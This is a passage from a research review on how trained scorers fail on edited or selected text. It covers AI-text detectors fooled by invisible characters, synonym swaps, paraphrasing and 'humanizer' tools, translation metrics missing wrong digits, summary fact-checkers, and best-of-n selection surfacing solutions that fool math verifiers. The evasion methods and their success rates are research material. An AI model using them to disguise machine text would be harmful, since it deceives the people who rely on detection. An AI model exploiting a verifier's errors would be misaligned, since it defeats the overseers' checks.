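The first three detectors are probability-based. The simplest, log-likelihood, averages the log probability of a text's tokens under a language model and labels predictable text "machine". It flagged 98 per cent of human documents after invisible characters were inserted, so the insertions must have raised the average and therefore lowered perplexity, probably because the same invisible character repeats and is easy to predict. But the characters also add many tokens, and a generator would almost never produce them, so the whole text is probably far less likely under its generator than before. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how improbable a text is when an edit changes the number of tokens.

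Invisible characters moved the two trained classifiers' AUROCs in opposite directions. The RoBERTa classifier's AUROC against unedited human text fell from 0.72 to 0.02, so it scored the altered machine text as more human than nearly all the human writing. RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.96, although none of the altered machine texts crossed its threshold. We might expect this difference if training hadn't determined the scores of such text, but the evidence is weak because the two classifiers also had different training data.

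RADAR's higher AUROC didn't make it a better detector. When Shill and Nandi compared altered machine text with altered human text, its AUROC was 0.57, close to guessing. Across nine detectors and eleven alterations, this comparison showed no significant improvements and 39 significant declines. The pattern was the same in a second collection of texts, where the log-likelihood detector flagged every human document that contained invisible characters.

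Simple cleaning largely fixed this problem without retraining. Stripping the invisible characters restored 97 per cent of the documents exactly, and every detector returned to its usual error rates. Replacing look-alike letters with the originals restored detection to 86–104 per cent of its earlier level. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) proposes using the evidence that cleaning discards, by comparing the raw text with its cleaned version and giving the difference to a classifier as a further sign of authorship. This would need care where human text contains the same unusual characters.

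Misspellings did little harm to any of these detectors, but few words were misspelled. The program found nothing to misspell in about 22 per cent of documents, while the synonym edits replaced a median of 21 per cent of the words.

Synonyms hurt the probability-based detectors because those detectors measure predictability, and the substitutes were less predictable than the words they replaced. The 2019 explanation is about trained classifiers, which Shill and Nandi describe as nearly unaffected because their AUROC hardly changed. At the 1 per cent threshold, though, RADAR lost a third of its detections and the RoBERTa classifier lost about a quarter.

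### Probable text that escapes detection

If detectors fail only on improbable text, rewording that keeps a text probable should not fool them. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested many alterations on one trained classifier. The classifier accepted machine text as human 34.65 per cent of the time after a mixture of small edits and 70.58 per cent of the time after paraphrasing. Translating the text into another language and back raised perplexity by only 6.40 and fooled the classifier just 2.40 per cent of the time, so rewording does not always work.

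Li and colleagues also tried attacks that query the classifier repeatedly while replacing words. Three of these attacks raised perplexity by 35 to 38 points, but they succeeded 96.58, 71.49 and 61.45 per cent of the time. Another raised perplexity by 181 points and succeeded only 49.90 per cent of the time. The choice of words clearly mattered at a given level of perplexity. This comparison is close to the test of equal-perplexity edits proposed earlier, except that there were no random edits to compare with.

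RAID's many unedited texts give better evidence. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the classifier trained on GPT-2's output caught 96.3 per cent of GPT-2's texts, 72.4 per cent of GPT-3's and 53.7 per cent of ChatGPT's. Under the largest GPT-2 model, their mean perplexities were 8.10, 8.12 and 9.31, compared with 21.2 for human text. Some texts could be improbable despite these low averages, and some of the GPT-2 texts came from a sampling method that penalises repeated words, which Dugan and colleagues couldn't use with GPT-3. Still, low probability under GPT-2 can't easily explain so many misses, so it does not seem to be necessary for a trained detector to fail.

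The penalty on repeated words lowered detection by up to 38 points, for detectors of every type. Repetition was one of the marks that the 2019 discriminators appeared to rely on, and a generator can avoid it without any editing. But the penalty also makes the generator choose less likely words, so it removes a mark and lowers the text's probability at the same time.

Human editing can also make machine-written text harder to detect. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024), in *Beemo*, asked 25 experienced editors to improve 2,187 responses from ten language models by correcting facts, cutting repetition and improving the flow. They also had two language models edit the same responses. The human-edited versions tended to evade detection, while the model-edited versions rarely passed as human.

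The amount of editing doesn't explain this. By one measure, the human editors changed 70 per cent of the text on average, GPT-4o changed 60 per cent and a Llama model 80 per cent. A language model probably replaces one set of signs of machine writing with another. The human editors' versions are more like sentence C than sentence D, because they contain the kind of writing people produce.

Commercial "humanizers" rewrite machine text so that detectors will miss it. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 humanizers and other paraphrasing tools. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate on student essays, rewriting lowered GPTZero's detection from 99.7 to 60.0 per cent and Binoculars' from 94.2 to 28.2 per cent. Some of the tools inserted invented citations or strings of question marks, but these detection figures come from the more fluent ones. Even with those, GPT-4o judged the rewrite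 more fluent than the original only 26 per cent of the time. Text can be fluent without being predictable, and the fall in Binoculars' detection suggests that rewriting made the wording less predictable.

*DAMAGE* has three authors, all of whom work for Pangram Labs, which sells a competing detector. The paper's figures for other companies' products therefore need the same caution as its figures for Pangram's own.

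### Training on edited text

Li and colleagues compared several ways of preparing a detector for altered text. The table shows how often each alteration fooled the detector, in per cent, so lower is better. The "small edits" and "paraphrases" rows are for detectors trained on those alterations alone. GREATER, their own method, trains a detector alongside an attacker, as RADAR does, but its attacker substitutes words instead of paraphrasing. The third column of results is the average over 11 alterations made without searching for the detector's mistakes. The last column is for GREATER's own attacker, which searches for those mistakes.

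| Extra training | Small edits | Paraphrase | Average of 11 | GREATER's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.65 | 70.58 | 33.75 | 96.58 |
| Small edits | 4.58 | 54.65 | 26.42 | 87.08 |
| Paraphrases | 32.33 | 6.27 | 24.41 | 84.34 |
| RADAR | 18.76 | 2.08 | 17.07 | 71.04 |
| GREATER | 8.85 | 3.45 | 1.78 | 46.08 |

Training on small edits removed detectors' weakness to small edits but left most of their weakness to paraphrase. Training on paraphrases did the reverse. Each method seems to teach the detector to recognise only the kind of alteration it was trained on.

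GREATER did much better on kinds of edit left out of its training. It trained on word substitutions but reduced the success rate of paraphrasing attacks from 70.58 to 3.45 per cent. Like Yin's method, it updates the attacker and the detector in turn, so the negatives get harder as the detector improves. Training against more persistent attackers also produced more resistant detectors.

Adversarial training made the detector's errors fewer and harder to find, but many remained. In a new search, GREATER's attacker fooled the detector that had trained against it 46.08 per cent of the time, though it needed about 191 queries per text instead of 63.

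The attacker alters only machine text, so the detector could learn to treat signs of alteration as evidence of machine writing. Li and colleagues report how often attacks succeed, but not how often the retrained detector flags edited human writing. Shill and Nandi's results show how different those two rates can be.

The choice of pretrained network mattered a great deal. Across seven detectors built on different networks, paraphrasing succeeded 22.95 to 97.14 per cent of the time before adversarial training and 1.73 to 43.40 per cent afterwards. The two smallest networks benefited least. A result from one network is therefore a poor guide to how much the same negatives will help another.

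*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), a later method, trains an attacker and a detector together. With 32 training examples it reached 99.46 per cent accuracy on a standard dataset, compared with 90.17 for GREATER and 86.08 for a plain RoBERTa classifier. Most of this advantage disappeared with 64 examples, when the plain classifier reached 99.43 per cent. The method can therefore learn from few examples, but these accuracies don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar edits.

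Pangram Labs trains its detector with what it calls hard-negative mining, where "negative" means human text. The company finds human documents that the detector wrongly labels "machine" (hard positives in this report's terms) and adds each to the training data with a machine-written "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. The pairs make it harder for the detector to rely on topic or length. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) explains that most documents are too easy to teach the detector much, because machine text often contains giveaways such as "delve". Masrour and colleagues say that mining reduces false positives (human text labeled "machine") and improves detection, but they give no separate figures for it.

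They tested training on humanized text by comparing two versions of a large classifier, both trained on human writing and the output of many recent language models. Humanized documents made up about 0.68 per cent of the second version's training data, and the training procedure repeated them to give them more weight.

| Measure | Without humanized text | With humanized text |
|---|---|---|
| Humanized text caught at 5% false positives | 95.74 | 98.26 |
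| Humanized text caught at the default threshold | 73.07 | 97.47 |
| Human text flagged at the default threshold | 0.27 | 3.40 |

The extra training greatly improved detection of humanized text at the default threshold, but mostly by shifting where the detector divided human from machine text. It also made the detector flag human text more than twelve times as often. At equal false-positive rates, the gain is only 2.5 points, because the first version could already separate nearly all humanized text from human text. The first version's high score also suggests that varied, modern negatives can protect against kinds of rewriting absent from the training data.

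Masrour and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to imitate rewrites that had fooled their detector. The detector still caught 93.2 per cent of the resulting rewrites at its default threshold. They ran one round of imitation, a weaker test than a search that queries the detector about every passage.

*IdeaLens* (2026) independently tested a later Pangram product and found a larger weakness. Pangram 4 caught 97.8 per cent of 4,920 machine-written peer reviews but only 78.5 per cent of 200 humanized ones. EditLens, a detector designed to estimate how much a language model has edited a text, fell from 88.3 per cent to zero. A third detector, ProseLens, still caught 99.0 per cent of the humanized reviews. The humanized sample is small, but the margin of error on Pangram's 78.5 per cent is about six points, much less than its 19-point fall.

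Three other recent detectors had similar trouble in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026), with accuracies below 75 per cent on paraphrased, humanized and back-translated text alike. The paper's own method resisted these changes better, but its false-positive rate on short documents reached 64 to 71 per cent in tests with two of three unfamiliar generators.

A false-positive rate measured on a benchmark may not hold elsewhere. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds for a 1 per cent false-positive rate on benchmark human text and found higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them rather than the writing.

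### What label an edited text should carry

All these error rates depend on how researchers label edited text. The training loss does not determine the right label for a passage with two authors. For the edited passage from 2019, "machine" is correct if the label is meant to show where the ending came from, but not if it is meant to show that the generator wrote every word.

Paraphrased human text raises the same problem. Binoculars flagged 14 per cent of the paraphrased human documents, and Shill and Nandi counted these as false accusations. But a language model had produced the final wording, so "machine" could be correct if the question is who chose the words. Masrour and colleagues also labelled humanized human text "human". They acknowledge that others might call it AI-generated, but they wanted the detector to ignore the rewriting and classify the text by its original author.

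Their detector also performed better when they humanized both human and machine text for training. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it detected 98.26 per cent of humanized text, compared with 96.83 per cent when they humanized only machine text. The difference is small, but consistent with Liu and colleagues' warning about one-sided labels.

People now commonly use language models to lightly edit human writing, and neither "human" nor "AI-generated" describes the result well. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had language models polish human texts to different degrees and ran 12 detectors on about 14,700 samples. The detectors often flagged even minimally polished text and had difficulty telling slight changes from extensive ones. Whether flagging polished text is an error depends on whether the user wants to find any use of a language model or only texts that a model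 composed.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds that language models leave consistent marks of style when they write a text but not when they edit one. A detector trained only on fully generated text may therefore learn marks that edited text lacks. Some word choices still distinguish edited texts from human writing. "Notably", for example, was 27.1 times as common in the edited texts.

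Several newer detectors give a graded answer. EditLens treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those between as edited. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word for AI editing and combines the results. The total rises when a language model edits a text further, falls when a person edits machine text, and hardly changes when one person edits another's writing. The fall after human editing is intended, but it would count as successful evasion if the detector still had to label the text "machine".

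Developers who add a middle category must still decide what counts as machine-written. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a detector with separate labels for human, polished and generated text. The detector classified at most 3 per cent of polished peer reviews as AI-generated, and its public demonstration currently groups polished text with human text.

Counting mixed text as machine text can raise a detector's false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both had low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a detection. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts both counted.

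## Scorers trained on edits: translation metrics and summary checkers

A text detector must label an edited passage as human or machine-written. Trained translation metrics instead learn from people's ratings on a scale, so their training data contain better and worse translations rather than positives and negatives. COMET is a widely used family of these metrics. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and where it goes wrong.

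The standard version of COMET takes the source sentence, the translation to be scored and a reference translation by a person. XLM-R, a language model pretrained on many languages, turns each text into a vector, and further layers turn the vectors into a score. The network learns to predict ratings that people gave to earlier translations, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of these ratings come from WMT, a yearly competition among many translation systems.

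COMET therefore can't do well in training just by learning the marks of one generator. Its ideal score is also different, because with squared error, the usual loss for predicting a number, the ideal score is the translation's average human rating. That rating doesn't depend on how often any system produces the translation, so the ideal score for a translation like sentence C is high only if raters would like it. But as before, a kind of error that is rare in the training data has little effect on the loss.

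The score still depends on which translations people rated. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–Chinese training examples, the average score of the same Chinese test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. Removing the highest-rated quarter lowered it to 0.751.

They also tested inputs that were probably absent from the training data. From English to German, a real system's translations averaged 0.837, empty translations 0.335, fluent but unrelated sentences 0.373, and unrelated sentences with shuffled words 0.244. An empty translation should score zero, but COMET still scored all these inputs far below real translations on average. Over eight language directions, an empty line outscored the real translation in only 21 of 12,861 cases. COMET penalized translations into the wrong language much less. When the target language was Ukrainian, Russian translations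 scored 0.807 and correct Ukrainian ones 0.832, probably because XLM-R gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in both languages.

### Choosing among 100 translations

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's errors by letting it choose translations. They trained one model to translate from German to English and another for the reverse, and drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction. A system has no human reference when it translates a new sentence, so the samples themselves took that role. The chosen translation is the candidate h with the highest value of

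(1/100) · Σⱼ COMET(source, h, hⱼ),

where h₁ to h₁₀₀ are the samples. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, favors the candidate that is most similar on average to all the others.

Some of the chosen translations had wrong numbers or names even though most of the samples had the right ones. One gave 1980 as the year a musician left his band, but the source had 1970. Another misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

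For comparison, Amrhein and Sennrich also chose translations with BLEU and chrF++, two older metrics that count the word or character sequences a translation shares with the reference. The table gives F1 scores for how well numbers matched the source and people's names matched a human translation. F1 is 100 when nothing is missing or added. Beam search, an ordinary decoding method, looks for a probable translation without using a metric. The last row is for a retrained COMET, described below.

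| Translation | Numbers, to English | Numbers, to German | Names, to English | Names, to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| Chosen by chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| Chosen by COMET (2020) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| Chosen by COMET (2021) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |
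| Chosen by retrained COMET | 92.65 | 90.17 | 66.48 | 60.48 |

Even human translations score below 100, partly because the matching program counts "15:00" as a wrong translation of "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the number mismatches by hand. They found real errors in 4.4 per cent of numbers with BLEU, 4.6 with chrF++, 7.2 with the 2020 COMET and 16.6 with the 2021 version, which was trained on errors marked by annotators rather than on overall ratings.

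Much of the 2021 version's weakness came from using machine samples as references. COMET had trained with human references, so this was itself a distribution shift. When the 2021 version instead chose the sample closest to two human translations, its F1 for numbers rose from 82.35 to 91.35 for translation into English and from 77.10 to 86.01 for translation into German. The 2020 version's figures hardly changed.

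### The cost of a wrong digit

Amrhein and Sennrich measured COMET's sensitivity directly by changing one number, name or ordinary noun in a human translation and recording how far the translation's average score against the 100 samples fell. They added, deleted or replaced one digit or letter, or swapped the whole word or number for another.

With the 2020 version, the score fell on average by 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns. Replacing a single digit lowered the score by only 0.024 for translations into English and 0.011 for those into German, while the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. Slightly better wording can therefore easily offset a wrong year, which explains how candidates with such errors win among 100 samples. An earlier WMT test found less of a problem because it compared translations that differed only in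 their numbers, and COMET mostly preferred the correct one. Real candidates seldom differ in only one respect.

Changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit produces another ordinary number. COMET's score therefore fell most for edits that made the text look strange, unlike that of the 2019 discriminator, which scored "a degree in edited" above real writing. Misspelling explains only part of the difference, because in translations into English, swapping a whole noun for another lowered the score by 0.320, while swapping a whole number lowered it by 0.064.

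COMET's sensitivity was also low when the references were good. When a beam search translation was changed and scored with two human translations as references, COMET's score fell by an average of 0.068 for changes to numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns.

### Retraining on synthetic errors

Amrhein and Sennrich suggested that wrong numbers and names were too rare in COMET's training data. To test this, they took every German–English or English–German system output in the data that contained a number or name, made one random change to it, and lowered its human rating by a fixed penalty. They used the same kinds of change as before, except noun edits and swaps of whole names. This added about 61,000 synthetic examples to about 640,000 originals. They trained one model for each of three penalties, measured in standard deviations of the human ratings. The table shows the average fall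 in score after each kind of edit, with the 100 samples as references.

| Version | Numbers | Names | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| Penalty 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
| Penalty 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

The largest penalty made COMET about ten times as sensitive to changed numbers and barely affected its agreement with human rankings of translation systems. Rarity therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem. The smallest penalty had so little effect that the random seed could explain it, since there was only one model per penalty.

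The model with the largest penalty also chose better translations than before (see the last row of the earlier table). Amrhein and Sennrich say it still can't beat the non-neural metrics. This is true for translation into German, where BLEU and chrF++ both did better. For translation into English, it beat chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names, but never beat both on the same measure.

The metrics have different scales, but we can compare how strongly each reacts to a changed number relative to a changed noun. This ratio is 0.16 for the original COMET, 1.17 for the retrained one, 0.94 for chrF++ and 1.61 for BLEU. For names, the ratio is 1.02 for the retrained COMET and about 1.6 for both chrF++ and BLEU. By this measure, retraining raised COMET above chrF++ for numbers, but it is still below both chrF++ and BLEU for names.

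If the model had learned its new labels perfectly, each edit would lower the score by exactly the penalty. With human references, edits to numbers lowered it by 0.090, 0.377 and 0.657 on average, or 45, 75 and 82 per cent of the three penalties. The shortfall was greatest for the smallest edits. At a penalty of 0.8, swapping a whole number lowered the score by 0.889 for translations into English and 0.827 for translations into German, while replacing one digit lowered it by only 0.472 and 0.437.

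Retraining also made the model more sensitive to swaps of whole names, which the retraining left out. Such a swap lowered the score by 0.122 before retraining and 0.267 after it for translation into English, and by 0.103 and 0.271 for translation into German. The change was larger for adding a single letter to a name, which the retraining included. That edit lowered the score by 0.054 before and 0.412 after for translation into English. So the model learned something general about names, but much less than it learned about the edits it trained on.

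More synthetic data didn't help. When Amrhein and Sennrich raised its share of the training set in steps from about 10 per cent to 100 per cent, the gap between nouns and the other two categories grew again. They explain that the model then had fewer correct examples to compare with the wrong ones. This fits the warning by Liu and colleagues about retraining on examples that nearly all have the same label.

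Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that retraining didn't fully fix the problem because of XLM-R. During pretraining, it may learn very similar vectors for different numbers, and for different rare words such as names, because they occur in similar contexts. If the vectors for a sentence with 1970 and one with 1980 are almost the same, the later layers have little information for telling them apart. The weak response to single digits fits this idea, as does earlier work they cite, in which pretrained language models often couldn't fill in how many legs a bird has.

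However, they didn't measure the vectors, and their training settings limited how much XLM-R could change. Training never updated its word vectors and updated the rest only in the second of two passes through the data. A longer retraining that also updated the word vectors might have had more effect. COMET also averages the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, which could dilute the effect of one digit even if XLM-R represents it well.

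The human ratings may also be part of the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich leave the question for later work, but they mention that raters may not have penalized some wrong numbers. If that happened, the original COMET was partly correct in predicting the ratings people would give, which was what it was trained to do. Its low sensitivity would then be a target mismatch, since the ratings did not fully reflect these errors, and the artificial penalties would have corrected the labels as well as adding missing examples.

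### Numbers and names in current metrics

Researchers now test metrics with challenge sets, which are collections of good translations, each paired with one containing a known error, to see whether the metric scores the good one higher. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built one called *ACES* that covers 68 kinds of error, from changed characters to mistakes that take world knowledge to detect. They advised metric developers to give more weight to the source sentence and to add language-specific information that multilingual vectors lack.

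Later training methods improved the overall result on this set only slightly. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) compared several ways of strengthening COMET, and only two beat the plain version's 9.8 on the set's weighted score. A version trained on augmented data reached 11.7, and one that also received labels for individual words reached 10.3.

Metrics that learn nothing from human ratings did surprisingly well at WMT in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that chrF and two metrics based on vector similarity led the ranking for individual passages, ahead of trained metrics that had been strong in recent years. They say they don't yet fully understand why. Large language models did best at ranking whole translation systems. That year's challenge sets exposed weaknesses with fluent but irrelevant text,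 gender bias, very poor translations and languages with little data. The main findings don't mention numbers or names.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), however, does find trouble with particular kinds of words. Every metric it tested scored the original translation higher than an unrelated one and one with shuffled words. But none was reliable for all types of error, and the metrics had trouble detecting wrong tenses, wrong titles and modern meanings given to ancient words. Most of these errors, like a wrong digit, leave the English sentence fluent.

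A 2025 translation competition used a separate measure for names. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) describes the contest, which covered ten language pairs and 34 systems and checked names against translations supplied by people. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), which describes one of the entries, argues that BLEU and COMET miss errors in names because a name is only a few tokens of a sentence. However, a system can pass some versions of a separate name check by adding the required name to the end of any translation.

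Wrong names are still not rare in some languages. They made up 16.5 per cent of the errors that annotators marked in system translations from Hebrew to English, compared with 1.4 per cent from English to Spanish, according to *REBEAL* (2026). In human translations, annotators rated 38.2 per cent of wrong names as major errors in the Hebrew data and 19.0 per cent from English to Russian. A metric would learn from such ratings to give many wrong names a small penalty, however many examples it was trained on.

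None of this work repeats the digit-by-digit test on newer metrics, so it's unclear how much a wrong digit lowers their scores. The evidence on names and titles suggests the general problem remains.

### Summary checkers trained on rule-made errors

COMET learned from the output of real systems and missed small edits. Some checkers of machine-written summaries learn from edits instead, and then have to find the errors that real systems make. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced FactCC, which judges whether a news article supports a given summary sentence.

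The training examples required no human labels. A program took sentences from news articles and labelled them correct, because an article supports its own sentences. It also reworded sentences by translating them into another language and back, and labelled those correct too. To make incorrect examples, it replaced a name or number with another from the same article, swapped a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". It repeated or deleted random words in both correct and incorrect examples, so that clumsy wording alone wouldn't reveal the label. This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them incorrect.

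Kryściński and colleagues then tested FactCC on 503 sentences they had labelled by hand, taken from the output of ten summarisation models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences, was 74.15 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The same kind of network scored only 51.51 and 52.07 per cent when trained separately on two datasets for related tasks, whose examples people had written or labelled. Training on artificial errors close to the task therefore worked much better than training on human examples from a different task.

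Most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries with common-sense errors. People spot these errors easily, but they are hard to produce with a rule, so the training data didn't include them.

### From artificial errors to real ones

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured the difference between artificial and real errors. They used two collections of news summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the wording of the article. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC story as the summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the story doesn't.

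They trained checkers on FactCC's rule-made edits and on a model's paraphrases of human summaries. For each summary, they used the model's tenth-best paraphrase, assuming that any new information in it was likely to be wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, for a checker that judges each grammatical link between two words separately and rejects a sentence if any link is unsupported.

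| Training errors | CNN/DailyMail, artificial | CNN/DailyMail, real | XSum, artificial | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made edits | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |

The checkers detected new artificial errors almost perfectly but performed close to chance on real XSum errors. Training on paraphrases from a real language model prepared them no better than training on the rule-made errors did.

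Accuracy was lower where the summaries' errors differed more from the training errors. In a sample of XSum summaries, about 60 per cent of the errors introduced information that wasn't in the article, whereas the name and number swaps used to train FactCC reuse details from the article. Errors in CNN/DailyMail mostly rearranged the article's own facts. One summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. That error is closer to a swap, although it comes from merging two statements.

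The XSum failure also has a simpler cause, which is wrong training labels. For these experiments, Goyal and Durrett edited the human summaries and labelled the unedited ones correct. They cite an earlier estimate that about 75 per cent of XSum's human summaries contain unsupported or wrong information. Many summaries labelled correct therefore contained the kind of error that the checker later had to find. A checker that learned these labels well would accept such errors, so part of the fall from 94.3 to 51.2 per cent is due to target mismatch.

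As training on CNN/DailyMail continued, the checker's accuracy on artificial errors rose steadily while its accuracy on real errors went up and down. Versions of the checker that did equally well on artificial errors could differ a lot on real ones, which fits what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

Training on real errors labelled by people worked much better for XSum. With only 2,000 summaries marked word by word, the same checker reached 78.7 per cent. With labels for whole sentences instead, a checker that judged the sentence as a whole reached 65.6 per cent, and one that looked for the unsupported link reached 70.9 per cent. Marking where the errors were therefore helped, as well as training on the right kind of error. But the best checker trained on XSum reached only 55.9 per cent on CNN/DailyMail, far below the 76.7 per cent reached by training on rule-made edits, because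 the errors in XSum differed from those it needed to find in CNN/DailyMail.

Changing the summarisation model had little effect on the checker's performance as long as the dataset stayed the same. For each of four models, Goyal and Durrett trained two checkers, one on labelled summaries that included the model's own and one on labelled summaries from other models only. The second checker did better for three of the models and scored 2.6 points lower for the fourth. All the models had trained on XSum, so they probably made similar errors. An unfamiliar generator isn't a problem in itself if the checker has seen the kinds of error it makes.

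These checkers used a network of 110 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate current language models would be on the same task. They are better evidence about the training data, because the same network was nearly perfect on one kind of error and close to guessing on another.

COMET and the summary checkers both failed when the test errors differed from the training errors, whether the change was from real output to edits or the reverse. The real summaries were no stranger than the edits and, if anything, less odd than "Snow wasn't predicted" with a random word repeated. A scorer can therefore fail on fluent, ordinary text if its training never required it to make the distinction being tested. The two cases aren't exact opposites, because the tasks and networks differ and COMET's wrong numbers also appeared in unedited samples.

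Retraining on the missing kinds of example helped in both cases, but some errors remained even on those kinds. COMET learned little more than half the penalty for a replaced digit. The XSum checker still had a balanced error rate of 21.3 per cent after training on human labels from the same collection, so distribution shift can't be the main cause of those errors. Two thousand training examples may have been too few. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Goyal and Durrett each marked the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which words were wrong only 74 per cent of the time.

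## Mathematics verifiers: failures among the generator's own samples

The summary checkers did badly when real errors differed from those in their training data. A mathematics verifier, a model trained to score whether a proposed solution is correct, can fail even on solutions from the generator that supplied its training examples. Verifiers are therefore a good case for separating the effect of selection from the effect of unfamiliar input.

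### More samples, then fewer right answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on about 7,500 of them, then sampled 100 solutions from it for each of those problems. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each new problem, the generator wrote n solutions and the one with the highest verifier score became the answer, a method called best-of-n selection.

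When a 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among 100 solutions per problem from a generator of the same size, the pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The pair's accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of searching further. The generator produced all of these solutions by ordinary sampling, and no attacker altered them.

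A mismatch between the training labels and the test criterion doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. Some training solutions were labelled correct because they reached the right answer, despite faulty reasoning, but the test counted such solutions as correct too. An ideal verifier would score every correct solution above every incorrect one, so its accuracy could only rise with n.

The distribution shifted in one small way between training and use. The generator had been fine-tuned on the training problems, so its solutions were probably better on those than on new ones. This difference is the same at every n, so it can't by itself explain why accuracy rose and then fell.

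A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer from this that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse cues that work for one generator's solutions, without checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Each candidate solution follows the generator's distribution, but the selected one doesn't, because solutions with higher scores are more likely to be selected. To measure the difference, let u be the share of the generator's samples that score no higher than a given solution. For a random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the solution's probability.

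The average logarithm of that factor, taken over selected solutions, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the selected distribution from the generator's. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = **log n − (n − 1)/n.**

This gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.0 for n = 400.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a generator can produce the same output more than once and the copies get the same score. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With n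 = 400 and δ equal to one in a billion, that is about 0.0003 nats. Solutions to school problems are short and some probably recur, so the true divergence at Cobbe and colleagues' peak may have been below 5.0.

Selection can't multiply any solution's probability by more than n, because a solution must be among the n samples to be selected. For n = 400, this limits the increase in log-probability to 6.0 nats. The five-word edit of 2019 lowered a passage's log-probability by about 69 nats, so best-of-400 selection would practically never return a text that improbable. The selected solution can also be ordinary under the generator, because the divergence measures how much more often selection returns it than the generator does, not how improbable it is.

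### Rare errors that selection makes common

The same limit applies to errors. If 0.01 per cent of a generator's solutions fool the verifier, they can make up as much as 4 per cent of the winners at n = 400.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the solutions to a hard problem are right. Another 0.01 per cent are wrong but get the highest scores of all, and the rest are wrong and get low scores. Selection succeeds if the n samples include a right solution and no fooling one, which has probability

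0.9999ⁿ − 0.9799ⁿ.

The chance that the verifier picks a correct solution is 2 per cent with one sample and 86 per cent with 100. It peaks at 97 per cent near n = 260, then falls to 73 per cent at n = 3,200. The verifier and the distribution of candidates are the same throughout. Solutions that fool the verifier may also have appeared in its training data. If they made up one in 10,000 of Cobbe and colleagues' roughly 750,000 training solutions, about 75 were included, labelled incorrect. But 75 examples have little effect on the loss, and if each fools the verifier in a different way, training on them does little to help it reject others.

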